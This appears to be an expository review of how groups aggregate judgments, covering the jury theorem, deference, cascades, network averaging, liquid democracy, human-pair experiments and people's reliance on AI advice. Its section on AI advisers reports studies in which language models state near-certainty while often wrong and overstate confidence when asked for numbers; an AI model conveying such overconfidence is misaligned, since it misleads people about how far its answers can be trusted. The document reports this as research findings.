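People are more likely to follow a leader they trust, so the copying rate may depend on how good the leader is. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, start with voters who know their own reliability and the leader's, and who follow the leader only if the leader is more reliable. If 99 voters are each right 60% of the time and the leader 59%, the voters ignore the leader and the group is right about 98% of the time. If the leader improves to 61%, they all follow, and the group's accuracy falls to 61%.

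This sudden switch is unrealistic, as Cato and Inoue acknowledge, so they also consider voters who follow a better leader somewhat more often. In one comparison, voters are right 55% of the time on their own. They have a 0.2 probability of following a leader who is right 80% of the time and a 0.05 probability of following one who is right 60% of the time. The jury theorem holds for these voters if the probability of following the leader is below about 0.09, so it holds only with the weaker leader.

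The weaker leader is better only for larger groups. By the same normal approximation as before, a group of 51 voters is right about 82% of the time with the better leader and 76% with the weaker one. The two are almost level at 99 voters, and at 399 the figures are 80% and 93%. The paradox therefore applies more to electorates than to committees. It also depends on the assumed copying rates, which Cato and Inoue chose for illustration.

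### Voting on a first judgment

Skipper's remedy is to separate what members believe from how they vote. A Humbleteer who has seen the captain's answer can reasonably believe it and still remember which answer seemed right beforehand. If all the Humbleteers vote for the answer that first seemed right to them, the team matches the Intransigents' 98%, even if its members now believe the captain.

The remedy also protects a team that has overrated its captain, because the rating no longer affects the votes. But it requires members to have a first judgment. On the quiz show they see the captain's answer before writing anything down, so some may never form a first judgment and others may misremember theirs. A team can avoid this problem by collecting all the answers before revealing any.

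However, members shouldn't disregard all advice. Suppose 100 voters, each right 55% of the time, can consult nonvoting outside advisers who are right 90% of the time.

- If each voter has a separate adviser, following the advice improves every vote and leaves the votes independent.
- If all the voters have the same adviser, following the advice makes the group exactly as reliable as that adviser.
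- If each pair of voters shares an adviser, following the advice leaves the equivalent of 50 independent votes at 90%. Skipper calculates that this raises the group's accuracy from about 82% to more than 99%.

Skipper concludes that voters should set advice aside only when the loss of independence lowers the group's accuracy more than the better votes raise it. By this test, even a single shared adviser can be worth following, since 90% accuracy is better than 82%. Applying the test requires knowing how reliable the voters and advisers are and which voters share an adviser. Skipper accepts that this may be hard to establish outside idealised examples. A group that overrates its shared adviser will also apply the test wrongly and follow advice it should have set aside.

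### The case for thinking for oneself

In *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, Hazlett argues that people who would rather work things out than take somebody's word benefit their society. He imagines hostages who will go free only if they jointly solve a hard arithmetic problem. They agree to work separately and compare answers, but one of them, Elinor, watches videos and copies her neighbour. This breaks their agreement and makes the group more likely to be wrong, because her answer can no longer serve as a check on her neighbour's. Hazlett thinks voters in a democracy are in a similar position.

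He limits the claim to competent people who vote, and he accepts that other considerations can outweigh it. The claim also allows for public debate, because someone convinced by an argument is relying on the argument and not on the speaker's word.

Hazlett's measure of dependence is too broad. He defines A's dependence on B as the increase in the probability that A votes a certain way once we know that B does. By this measure, two strangers who are each right 90% of the time would count as heavily dependent. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, A votes "yes" half the time overall but 82% of the time when B does, because both are usually right. The dependence that matters for the group is between their errors. Hazlett's conclusion that reliability falls as dependence rises also needs Skipper's exception for a leader who is much better than the voters.

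Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts have a reason to avoid deferring to one another, because laypeople often rely on expert agreement, which is stronger evidence when each expert has assessed the question for themselves. Dellsén later restricts the argument to people whom others might consult on the issue, so it gives a chemist no reason to avoid deferring to historians about history. Wright, in *Value of independence between experts*, disputes Dellsén's formal result but still finds value in expert autonomy, and argues that groups of experts also benefit from covering a wider range of perspectives.

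### Whether following a leader must destroy independence

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that people can follow the same leader and still vote independently in the sense that the theorem requires. In his main example, a leader who does not vote is right 80% of the time. Two voters are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader on 60% of questions. He assigns probabilities to every combination of right and wrong answers so that both voters are right on 36% of questions, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires. In his comparison case without deference, each voter is right only 55% of the time, so following the leader makes their votes more accurate without making them dependent.

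The voters achieve this by choosing well when to disagree with the leader. If they agreed with the leader on a random 60% of answers, they would be right only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time, and their votes would not be independent. Estlund compares them to a newspaper reader who usually votes as the editorials recommend but can detect the paper's blind spots. The members who copied their captain with a fixed probability had no such skill, so the jury theorem failed for them.

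If his example is extended to many voters whose votes are independent once the leader's answer is fixed, selective deference helps a group of 99 but harms a group of many thousands. The group of 99 is right about 90% of the time, compared with 84% for 99 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time. The larger group is also right only about 90% of the time, because when the leader is wrong, each voter is right only half the time, and so is the majority. With the same number of independent voters, the majority would almost always be right.

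Estlund offers another table to show that voters can be independent overall, when the leader is right, and when the leader is wrong. The figures do not quite support this, because when the leader is wrong, both voters are right 23.75% of the time, and independence would require 25%. No table could meet all three conditions unless the voters were right equally often whether the leader was right or wrong. His more modest conclusion, that a shared influence does not by itself show that votes are dependent, still holds. He leaves open whether real voters ever defer in the way his examples require.

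### Answering one after another

Deference can lower accuracy even in a group without a leader. In an *information cascade*, members answer in turn, and each sees all the earlier answers. Abhijit Banerjee described the problem in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose members vote in turn and see all earlier votes. Each is right 60% of the time and knows that the others are too. The first member votes on private judgment. If the second agrees, the third sees two votes for one answer and has at most one private judgment against it, so the third votes with them regardless. The fourth learns nothing new from that vote and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

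The group thus adopts the answer of the first pair to agree. Two members are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so a cascade is correct 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the time. A cascade has a 97% chance of starting within the first ten answers. With 99 members, accuracy is about 69% when they vote in turn and 98% when they vote simultaneously, even though no member misjudges anyone's reliability or reasons badly.

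Cascades are fragile if some members have better information. A member who is right more than 69% of the time would trust their own judgment over the cascade, and their vote would give later members new evidence. Cascades also depend on members seeing only one another's answers. If members could see how strong the evidence behind each answer was, later members could tell that a long run of agreement rested on two opinions.

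In *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, Ding and Pivato (2021) model a group whose members exchange evidence. Each member holds some private pieces of evidence, all equally reliable, and reveals one only when the current majority disagrees with that member's opinion. For example, one member has five pieces of evidence for "yes", two members have one piece each for "no", and a fourth has none. An initial vote gives "no", two to one. The member with five pieces then begins to reveal them, and the group eventually settles on "yes", as it would if everyone could see all the evidence.

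Ding and Pivato prove that the group always reaches the decision it would make with full information if only one dissenter speaks at a time. The proof assumes that no two members hold the same evidence and that at least one member's evidence is evenly balanced. It also assumes that either the evidence known to all is balanced at the start or somebody's opinion differs from it. If all dissenters speak at once, the guarantee covers only groups with at most four members whose private evidence favours one side. In larger groups, many people may reveal evidence for the same side simultaneously, shifting opinion so far that nobody still disagrees and the contrary evidence stays private.

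### Repeated averaging in networks

Members who give numerical estimates can defer by moving part of the way towards one another. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's:

x(t + 1) = W·x(t)

Here x(t) lists the estimates after t rounds, and each row of W gives the weights one member assigns. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, and keeps some weight on their own estimate, all the estimates converge to the same weighted average of the original ones. A member's weight in that average depends on who listens to them, who listens to those people, and so on.

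Small weights can add up to a large influence. Suppose that in every round, each of the 98 ordinary members of a team gives a weight of 10% to the captain's estimate and 90% to their own. The captain gives 10% to the average of the others and 90% to the captain's own estimate. The captain's original estimate then makes up 10% of each member's estimate after one round, 34% after five rounds, and eventually 50%. The members give the captain half the say without intending to, because they count the captain's original estimate again each time they hear the captain's latest one.

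If everyone's errors are independent and equally large on average, the 99-person team's final estimate is only about as accurate as the average of four people's estimates. The captain's 50% weight would be too high even if the captain were much more accurate than the others. A captain whose typical error is half as large as the others' should have about 4% of the total weight. Giving that captain 50% makes the team's typical error about two and a half times that of a plain average. Stopping after one round avoids most of this loss of accuracy, because averaging the team's estimates at that point gives the captain only 11% of the weight.

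Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson's *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010) shows that, when the original estimates are independent and right on average, such a group converges on the correct value as it grows only if its most influential member's influence shrinks towards zero. The captain's influence stays at 50% however many members join. The network researcher Damon Centola describes the same contrast in human groups in Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017), saying that people who exchange ideas improve one another's judgment when all have equal influence, but that an opinion leader can lead the whole group astray.

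### Passing votes to better voters

In *liquid democracy*, members either vote themselves or give their vote to somebody they consider better informed, who can also pass it on. This makes deference visible, because the group can see how many votes each person holds.

Delegation can raise or lower the same group's accuracy, even when members delegate only to people more reliable than themselves. Suppose that 33 of 99 members are right 70% of the time and the other 66 are guessing. If everyone votes directly, the majority is right about 91% of the time. If the guessers divide their votes evenly among the better members, so that each holds three, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If the guessers all delegate to the same better member, that member decides the outcome alone and accuracy falls to 70%.

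In *Liquid Democracy* (2018), Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia asked whether any rule for delegating votes could sometimes definitely improve a group's accuracy and never do appreciable harm in large groups. They proved that no rule can meet both requirements if each member decides only by looking at which of their own contacts are more accurate. Such members can't know whether everyone else has chosen the same person. A rule that coordinates the delegations and limits how many votes one person can collect can meet both requirements.

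*In Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2021), by Daniel Halpern and colleagues including Procaccia, is more optimistic. They assume that members delegate partly at random, with some tendency to choose more reliable people. Under several versions of this assumption, they show that the average quality of the votes rises and that votes are unlikely to concentrate enough to cause harm. The two papers differ in the behaviour they consider, since Kahng and colleagues require a rule to be safe in every possible network, including one where everybody knows the same expert, while Halpern and colleagues study more varied choices. A public ranking of members by stated reliability would push a group towards the worse case by directing everyone to the same person.

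### Simulations of groups that deliberate

Computer simulations can combine features that are hard to handle in a proof, such as gradual trust and irregular networks. In *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, Ulrike Hahn, Jens Ulrik Hansen and Erik Olsson (2020) simulated people who start out undecided, consult outside sources and tell their contacts what they think. Groups did worse when people had more contacts and when those contacts also knew one another, because both made it easier for the network to settle on a false opinion.

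In *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well* (2019), Hahn, Momme von Sydow and Christoph Merdes found that changing who communicates with whom could make a majority more likely to be wrong, even when individual accuracy stayed largely the same. The quiz team with an overrated captain is a simpler example of this pattern.

*Talk isn't Always Cheap*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, simulates group discussions in which members change their minds both because they learn from people they consider more expert and because they conform to gain approval. The groups could outperform their best member if members typically did better than chance at recognising who was more expert, and if their network left nobody isolated and contained no cliques. Members fail to meet even this low standard for recognising expertise when misleading signals, such as an undeserved title, consistently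 direct them to the wrong person.

The simulations also suggest that adding a few members who never conform can improve a group's decisions, even if those members recognise expertise no better than chance. The paper gives AI agents as an example, although the language models that Pappu and colleagues tested tended to compromise.

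## Experiments with human groups

Experiments with people can test whether real groups recognise their more reliable members and give their opinions the right weight. Many of these experiments use pairs, because two people who disagree have no majority and must decide whose answer to trust.

### Pairs looking for a faint target

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays of six striped patches in quick succession, each for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person decided alone which display it was in. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. They then learned the correct answer. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, a later article about the experiment, the discussions had no time limit.

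The researchers measured each person's *sensitivity*, s, which is how steeply their answers switch from "first" to "second" as the contrast difference shifts towards the second display. At any contrast difference, a more sensitive person is more reliable. In all 15 pairs in the first experiment, the weaker member was more than half as sensitive as the stronger one. The pairs' joint decisions were more sensitive than the stronger members' own decisions.

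To explain this gain, Bahrami and colleagues compared four models of what pairs exchange. The last two columns of the table give the pair's predicted sensitivity when the stronger member has a sensitivity of 1 and the weaker member has 0.8 or 0.3.

| What the members exchange | Pair's sensitivity | Weaker member at 0.8 | Weaker member at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, with a coin toss if they differ | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
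| Answers only, but feedback teaches them whom to follow | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence on each question | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What they saw and how noisy their perception is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

The first two models predict that a pair never outperforms its better member, so they can't account for the result. The other two make almost the same predictions for pairs of similar ability.

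In the confidence-sharing model, each person perceives the contrast difference with a random error of standard deviation σ, and their sensitivity, s, is proportional to 1/σ. Their confidence is the perceived difference divided by their own σ. The pair adds the two confidences, counting confidence in the second display as positive and confidence in the first as negative, and the sign of the total gives the joint answer. The average total is proportional to s₁ + s₂. The random part of each confidence has a standard deviation of 1, so that of the total has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing the average total by this standard deviation gives the pair's sensitivity, (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

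If s₁ belongs to the stronger member, the pair does better than that member only when

(s₁ + s₂)/√2 > s₁, which means s₂/s₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

At a contrast difference where the stronger member is right 80% of the time, a partner with 0.8 times that member's sensitivity is right 75% of the time, and the pair is right 86% of the time. If the partner has only 0.3 times the stronger member's sensitivity, the partner is right 60% of the time and the pair 78%, so the stronger member would do better alone.

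This loss occurs because confidence in this model overstates the weaker member's reliability, so the pair weights its members incorrectly. In the mathematics of weighted voting, correct weights never make a group less accurate than its best member. Suppose every question has the contrast difference just described, and a person perceives a difference twice as large as their own typical error. The odds that they are right are 29 to 1 if they are the stronger member, but less than 3 to 1 if they are the partner with 0.3 of the sensitivity, because most of what that partner perceives is noise. The pair treats the two as equally confident. If the members could also convey how noisy their perception was, the pair would be right 81% of the time.

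In a second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly degraded the display of one member, both or neither, chosen at random on each trial. Pairs with equally clear displays again beat their better member. With unequal displays, they did about as well as the better member on average. But when the weaker member had less than 0.4 times the better member's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the better member, as the model predicts. A line relating the pair's relative performance to the ratio of sensitivities had an intercept of 0.74 and a slope of 0.6, close to the 0.71 the model predicts for both.

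There is less evidence of losses than of gains, because the losses appear in only some of the 22 measurements with unequal displays. The design also made it hard to discount a poor partner, since group members did not know about the added noise, which moved unpredictably between them. A lasting difference in ability should be easier to notice.

### Following the more confident member

Under the confidence-sharing model, a pair always adopts the answer of its more confident member. If the two disagree, their confidences have opposite signs, and the one with the larger magnitude determines the sign of the total. The pair could in principle follow this rule without any discussion.

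In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) tested the rule of always following the more confident member on 29 pairs of men doing a similar task. Each man marked his answer and his confidence, in up to five steps, before the pair made a joint decision. The researchers put the confidence marks on a common scale and calculated how well each pair would have done by following the rule. The rule did better than the better member alone when the weaker member's sensitivity was more than about 0.6 times the better member's, and worse when it was below that.

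The threshold is higher than the model's 0.41, probably because people's confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy than the model assumes. The men tended to be more confident when they were right, but the association averaged only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. Response speed was an even worse guide, and a rule that always followed the faster man beat the better member in only five pairs.

The pairs' own decisions were about as accurate as the rule's when the two men were similar and more accurate when they were not. Pairs also tended to side with the man whose confidence better distinguished his right answers from his wrong ones, which suggests that they were judging how reliable each other's confidence was. They may not have needed to talk to do this, since the researchers found no significant difference between pairs who could discuss their disagreements and pairs whose members saw only each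 other's marks. However, with 14 pairs in one condition and 15 in the other, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Overconfidence could undermine the rule. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which working together increased decision errors more in overconfident pairs than in underconfident or well-calibrated ones, as well as research showing that confident people often dominate group discussions. If both members were equally overconfident, the rule would still pick the same person. The larger increase in errors may therefore have occurred because one member was more overconfident than the other, or because the pairs acted on answers they should have doubted.

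### Knowing who is better

In their last two experiments, Bahrami and colleagues separated knowing which member of a pair is usually right from knowing who is right on a particular question. In one, 14 pairs learned the correct answer after every trial, so they could work out who was better, but they could tell each other only their answers. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them to decide. These pairs did no better than their better member. In the other, 11 pairs could talk freely but never learned the correct answers, and they beat their better member. A pair that knows only who is usually better can at most match that person, because doing better requires knowing when to trust the weaker member.

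Even when a pair knows which member is better at the task, it may not use that knowledge. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Denmark, Iran and China (*Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, 2015). The participants were 98 men working in pairs (Medical Xpress, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions*, 2015). In each of 256 trials, both men answered separately. If they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and made the final decision (Pacific Standard, *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*).

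Mahmoodi and colleagues estimated how much weight each man gave his partner's opinion relative to his own, and compared it with the best possible weight. In all three countries, the men gave the two opinions nearly equal weight, however much they differed in ability. Bang and Frith discuss this equality bias in their review. It persisted when the researchers told the men how far apart their abilities were, and when they paid the men for joint accuracy. With near-equal weighting, the better member of a pair listens to his partner too much and the weaker member listens too little.

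The confidence-sharing model gives a rough estimate of how much this bias lowers accuracy. At the contrast difference used above, a pair with a sensitivity ratio of 0.3 is right 78% of the time with equal weights on both members' confidence and 81% of the time with correct weights. For a pair with a ratio of 0.8, the difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point. The bias therefore matters little between people of similar ability, and people who usually work with their equals may have no reason to lose it. Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, gave Medical Xpress an example of when it would matter, in which housemates choose their utility suppliers by giving everyone an equal say although one of them understands money far better.

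The failure of feedback is surprising because, in older studies, the most competent member came to dominate a group's decisions once the group had clear feedback about the right answer. Bahrami and colleagues based their second model on those studies. The type of task may explain the difference. A person who solves a puzzle can often show the others why the solution works, whereas someone who has glimpsed a faint patch can only insist on having seen it. If so, telling a group who its expert is should help most when the expert can demonstrate the answer. This explanation may not hold for every kind of group, because the language models that Pappu and colleagues told which of them was the expert also tended to compromise, on a ranking task where the expert could give reasons.

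In theory, deference before a vote can make up for a group's equality bias, but only if it is mainly the less reliable members who defer to the more reliable ones. In the pair with a ratio of 0.3, if the weaker member adds the stronger member's confidence to their own before the pair weights the two views equally, the stronger member's confidence counts twice. The pair's accuracy then rises from 78% to about 81%, almost what correct weighting would achieve. If the stronger member defers to the weaker one in this way instead, accuracy falls to about 73%.

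### Confidence-weighted voting in groups of three

In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) studied whether a group would let one confident member overrule two hesitant ones, which experiments with pairs can't show. They tested seven groups of three students. Each student watched a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or from a biased one that produced red 60% of the time. In each trial, the same coin generated a different sequence for each group member, so their errors were independent. The students first reported their answers and confidence separately, then talked and gave a joint answer and confidence.

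In one of the four scenarios, the first student's sequence favours the fair coin with a probability of 81%, while the other two students' sequences favour the biased coin with probabilities of 58% and 72%. An equal vote picks the biased coin. Under log-odds weighting, the first student's vote counts for 1.45 and the other two count for 0.32 and 0.94, or 1.27 together, so the weighted vote picks the fair coin.

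The groups chose the answer that the combined evidence supported in 76.2% of trials. Meyen and colleagues also applied the log-odds rule to the students' individual answers and confidence, and it achieved the same score, while an equal vote scored 66.7%. Discussion therefore did as well as a rule that is optimal when confidence is accurate and errors are independent. However, the lead over the equal vote was only eight decisions out of 84, and the researchers deliberately included scenarios in which one confident student should outweigh the other two. The advantage would be smaller in groups where the majority is usually better informed.

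The groups did not follow the log-odds rule exactly. To measure the difference, Meyen and colleagues raised each weight to a power β, where β = 1 gives the log-odds rule and β = 0 gives an equal vote. The average estimate for the seven groups was 0.67, so confident members had more say than the others, but less than they should have had. In the scenario above, this value changes the first student's weight to 1.28 and the other two students' combined weight to 1.43, so the majority now wins. The error doesn't matter much in this case, because the probability of the fair coin given all the evidence is only 54%.

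This estimate is much less certain than the finding that groups used confidence at all. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.95, and when the researchers penalised their model for its extra parameter, it did no better than one with β fixed at 1.

The students' individual confidence was also biased in a way that pushes groups towards equal weighting. They were overconfident when the evidence was weak and underconfident when it was strong, a pattern known as the *hard–easy effect*. For one sequence that supported the correct answer with a probability of only 54%, their confidence averaged 62%, which triples a student's weight in log-odds terms, from 0.16 to 0.49. When a sequence supported the correct answer at 88%, the line fitted to their reports puts average confidence at about 85%, which lowers the weight from 1.99 to about 1.70. The bias therefore shifts weight from the best-informed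 member to members with weak evidence. This effect adds to the tendency measured by β, which describes how groups use the confidence that members report.

The groups of students were underconfident on easy trials but not overconfident on hard ones. They were also less confident than their members' individual reports warranted. In the fitted model, a weighted total that justifies 90% confidence produces a reported confidence of about 76%. Such caution would be sensible if members were likely to make the same errors, but in this experiment they were not.

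Real groups rarely have independent evidence of this kind. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists who all look at the same X-ray. They also point to questions on which most people are confidently wrong, where weighting by confidence could make a group more certain of the wrong answer. Such cases were too rare in their data to show how real groups would respond.

### Talking before voting

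Discussion can also give a group information that weighting its members' votes cannot. Meyen and colleagues describe three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece of exonerating evidence. All three would therefore vote "guilty", and no set of positive weights could change the result. If they talk, they can discover that together they have three reasons to acquit and only two to convict.

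Meyen and colleagues cite a lie-detection experiment in which real groups were more accurate than a simulated majority vote, even though people's confidence was badly calibrated. They suggest that the group members may have pooled evidence. Another possibility is that people conveyed their confidence better in conversation than on the experiment's nine-point scale.

Talking can also remove the independence that makes voting effective. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, asked 250 students, in groups of five, to judge whether political and general-knowledge statements were true. The groups could exchange messages for up to three minutes before voting in some sessions, but could not communicate in others. Everyone in a group stood to earn a dollar if the majority was right. The researchers called a statement easy if students had leaned towards the right answer beforehand more than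 60% of the time, and hard if they had done so less than 40% of the time.

| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |
| All | 52% | 60% | 53% | 60% |

Chat made group decisions more accurate overall and doubled their accuracy on hard statements. On easy statements, it raised the accuracy of individual votes from 77% to 81% but lowered that of group decisions from 92% to 83%. The jury theorem suggests that this happened because chat made the votes much less independent. If five people vote independently and each is right 77% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, as in the groups without chat. If each is right 81% of the time, the majority is right 95%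 of the time when they vote independently, but only 81% when they always vote alike. The groups with chat were much closer to the second figure.

The same loss of independence helped on hard statements. Five independent voters who are each right 44% of the time produce a correct majority only 39% of the time, whereas groups that chatted first were right 44% of the time, as often as their members. Most of the improvement, however, came from the members' votes, which rose from 33% to 44% correct. The chat transcripts show members sharing facts and reasoning together, especially about difficult statements.

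A group can't easily use these results to decide when to talk, because it would have to know in advance whether most of its members were likely to be right. Burdea and Woon describe the comparison by difficulty as exploratory, since they couldn't tell beforehand which statements would be hard. They also reshuffled the groups before every round and gave no feedback until the voting was over, so nobody could learn whose opinion deserved more weight. A committee that has worked together for years might gain more from discussion because its members know each other's strengths, or less because everyone defers to the same person.

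Chat also changed what participants learned from the votes. At the end of the experiment, the students saw how their groups had voted and again stated how likely each statement was to be true. Those who had voted without chatting adjusted their beliefs slightly, treating the other votes as weak evidence. Those who had chatted first did not show this pattern. Burdea and Woon suggest that what people had learned in discussion overrode the information in the votes. It is reasonable to give little weight to votes that mostly repeat a discussion one took part in.

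## Experiments with people who take advice from AI

Someone who disagrees with an AI adviser has to decide how much weight to give its answer, as two people who disagree must do with each other. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better alone, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

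A correctly weighted group is never less accurate than its best member, so these losses suggest that people overruled good advice, followed bad advice, or both. Despite the average loss, the person adds something in some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges who received AI recommendations about bail with the AI deciding alone. The judges moved towards the recommendations, but the AI alone did worse on false positives (needless demands for cash bail). The judge with the AI was the better choice if a false positive does about as much harm as a false negative, or more.

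### What people go by when they weigh an AI's answer

People can judge an adviser's reliability most directly from its track record, but they often never learn whether the advice was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied what people use instead. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots. They then heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, which were recorded voices with preset accuracy and confidence, and could revise their answer. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups learned to value advisers who were more accurate or better calibrated.

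The volunteers without feedback seem to have judged advisers by how often they agreed with them, giving agreement more weight when they were sure of their own answer. If errors are independent, this ranks advisers correctly, as with the fallible judge of reliability described earlier. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%.

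This method fails when the adviser and the person being advised make the same mistakes. An adviser that shares all the person's errors always agrees with them and so looks perfect, even though it is right only 70% of the time. When Pescetelli and Yeung made errors correlated, this distorted trust as expected. Their advisers were not AI systems, but the problem could easily arise with language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up common misconceptions.

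People also judge an answer by how confident it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models to answer exam questions in five languages and to say how sure they were. When GPT-4o expressed near-certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Two of Meta's Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of such answers. A group member who is right 85% of the time should get a log-odds weight of about 1.7, compared with 4.6 for one who is right 99% of the time, so treating GPT-4o's near-certain answers as 99% reliable would give them far too much weight.

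People rely less on an AI answer that begins with "I think", but models seldom hedge unless asked to. Earlier work cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, but bilingual participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English.

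Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may make overconfidence worse. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to choose a number, usually the top of the scale. Numbers are the easiest form of confidence to use in a weighting formula, such as the one used by the fact-checking team described at the start, but they were the least reliable form in this test.

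### How accurate people think a language model is

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between a model's reliability and people's estimates of it. Their 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers computed the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer), which participants never saw.

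One measure of success is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 (Google), multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
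| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models contained useful information about which of their answers were right, but their explanations showed little of it. People also overestimated the models' overall accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average and were mostly too high. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic were off by just as much.

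Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them so that the models' internal confidence was spread evenly, which left GPT-3.5 right on only 55% of the multiple-choice set and PaLM2 on 50%. Participants used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, however, since a wide spread of confidence should have made that easier.

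In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Explanations that included wording such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. Longer explanations raised it without helping people to spot errors (the discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of confidence alone). When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

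Their decisions did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The model was right on about half of all questions, so participants tended to overrule it where it was less reliable. Their own answers were also better than a random pick among the other three options, which would have been right about 20% of the time, but still worse than the model's. Calibrated confidence can help people see when to look for a better answer, but it improves their decisions only if they can find one.

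### Advice from a panel of AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs on three tasks: predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that make a prediction by applying a series of tests to the case. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o turned each tree's decision steps into a short explanation. Participants answered, saw the advice and answered again.

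Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. Their final accuracy on the income task was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64% with one AI to 68% with three. The number of AIs had no clear effect on predictions of reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The next table shows how often people with a panel of five advisers switched answers when their first answer differed from the majority's. The last column gives the probability that the majority is right, assuming the advisers err independently and leaving out the person's own answer.

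| Panel's votes | Switched, income | Switched, reoffending | Switched, dating | Majority right if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% | 70% |

People gave more weight to larger majorities, as they should. With panels of five, their accuracy rose on all three tasks after a 4–1 vote but on none after a 3–2 vote. With panels of three, it rose on every task after a 2–1 vote. After a unanimous vote, it rose on every task except income, where people had already done well.

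Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement after 3–2 votes to confusion. Their participants did report being confused by disagreement, but confusion isn't needed to explain the result. Two votes on each side cancel out, so a 3–2 majority is no more reliable than a single adviser, which is right 70% of the time. When the majority disagrees with a person who is right 64% of the time, it is right with probability 0.252/0.444, or 57%. Even someone who weighed the votes perfectly would gain little from switching.

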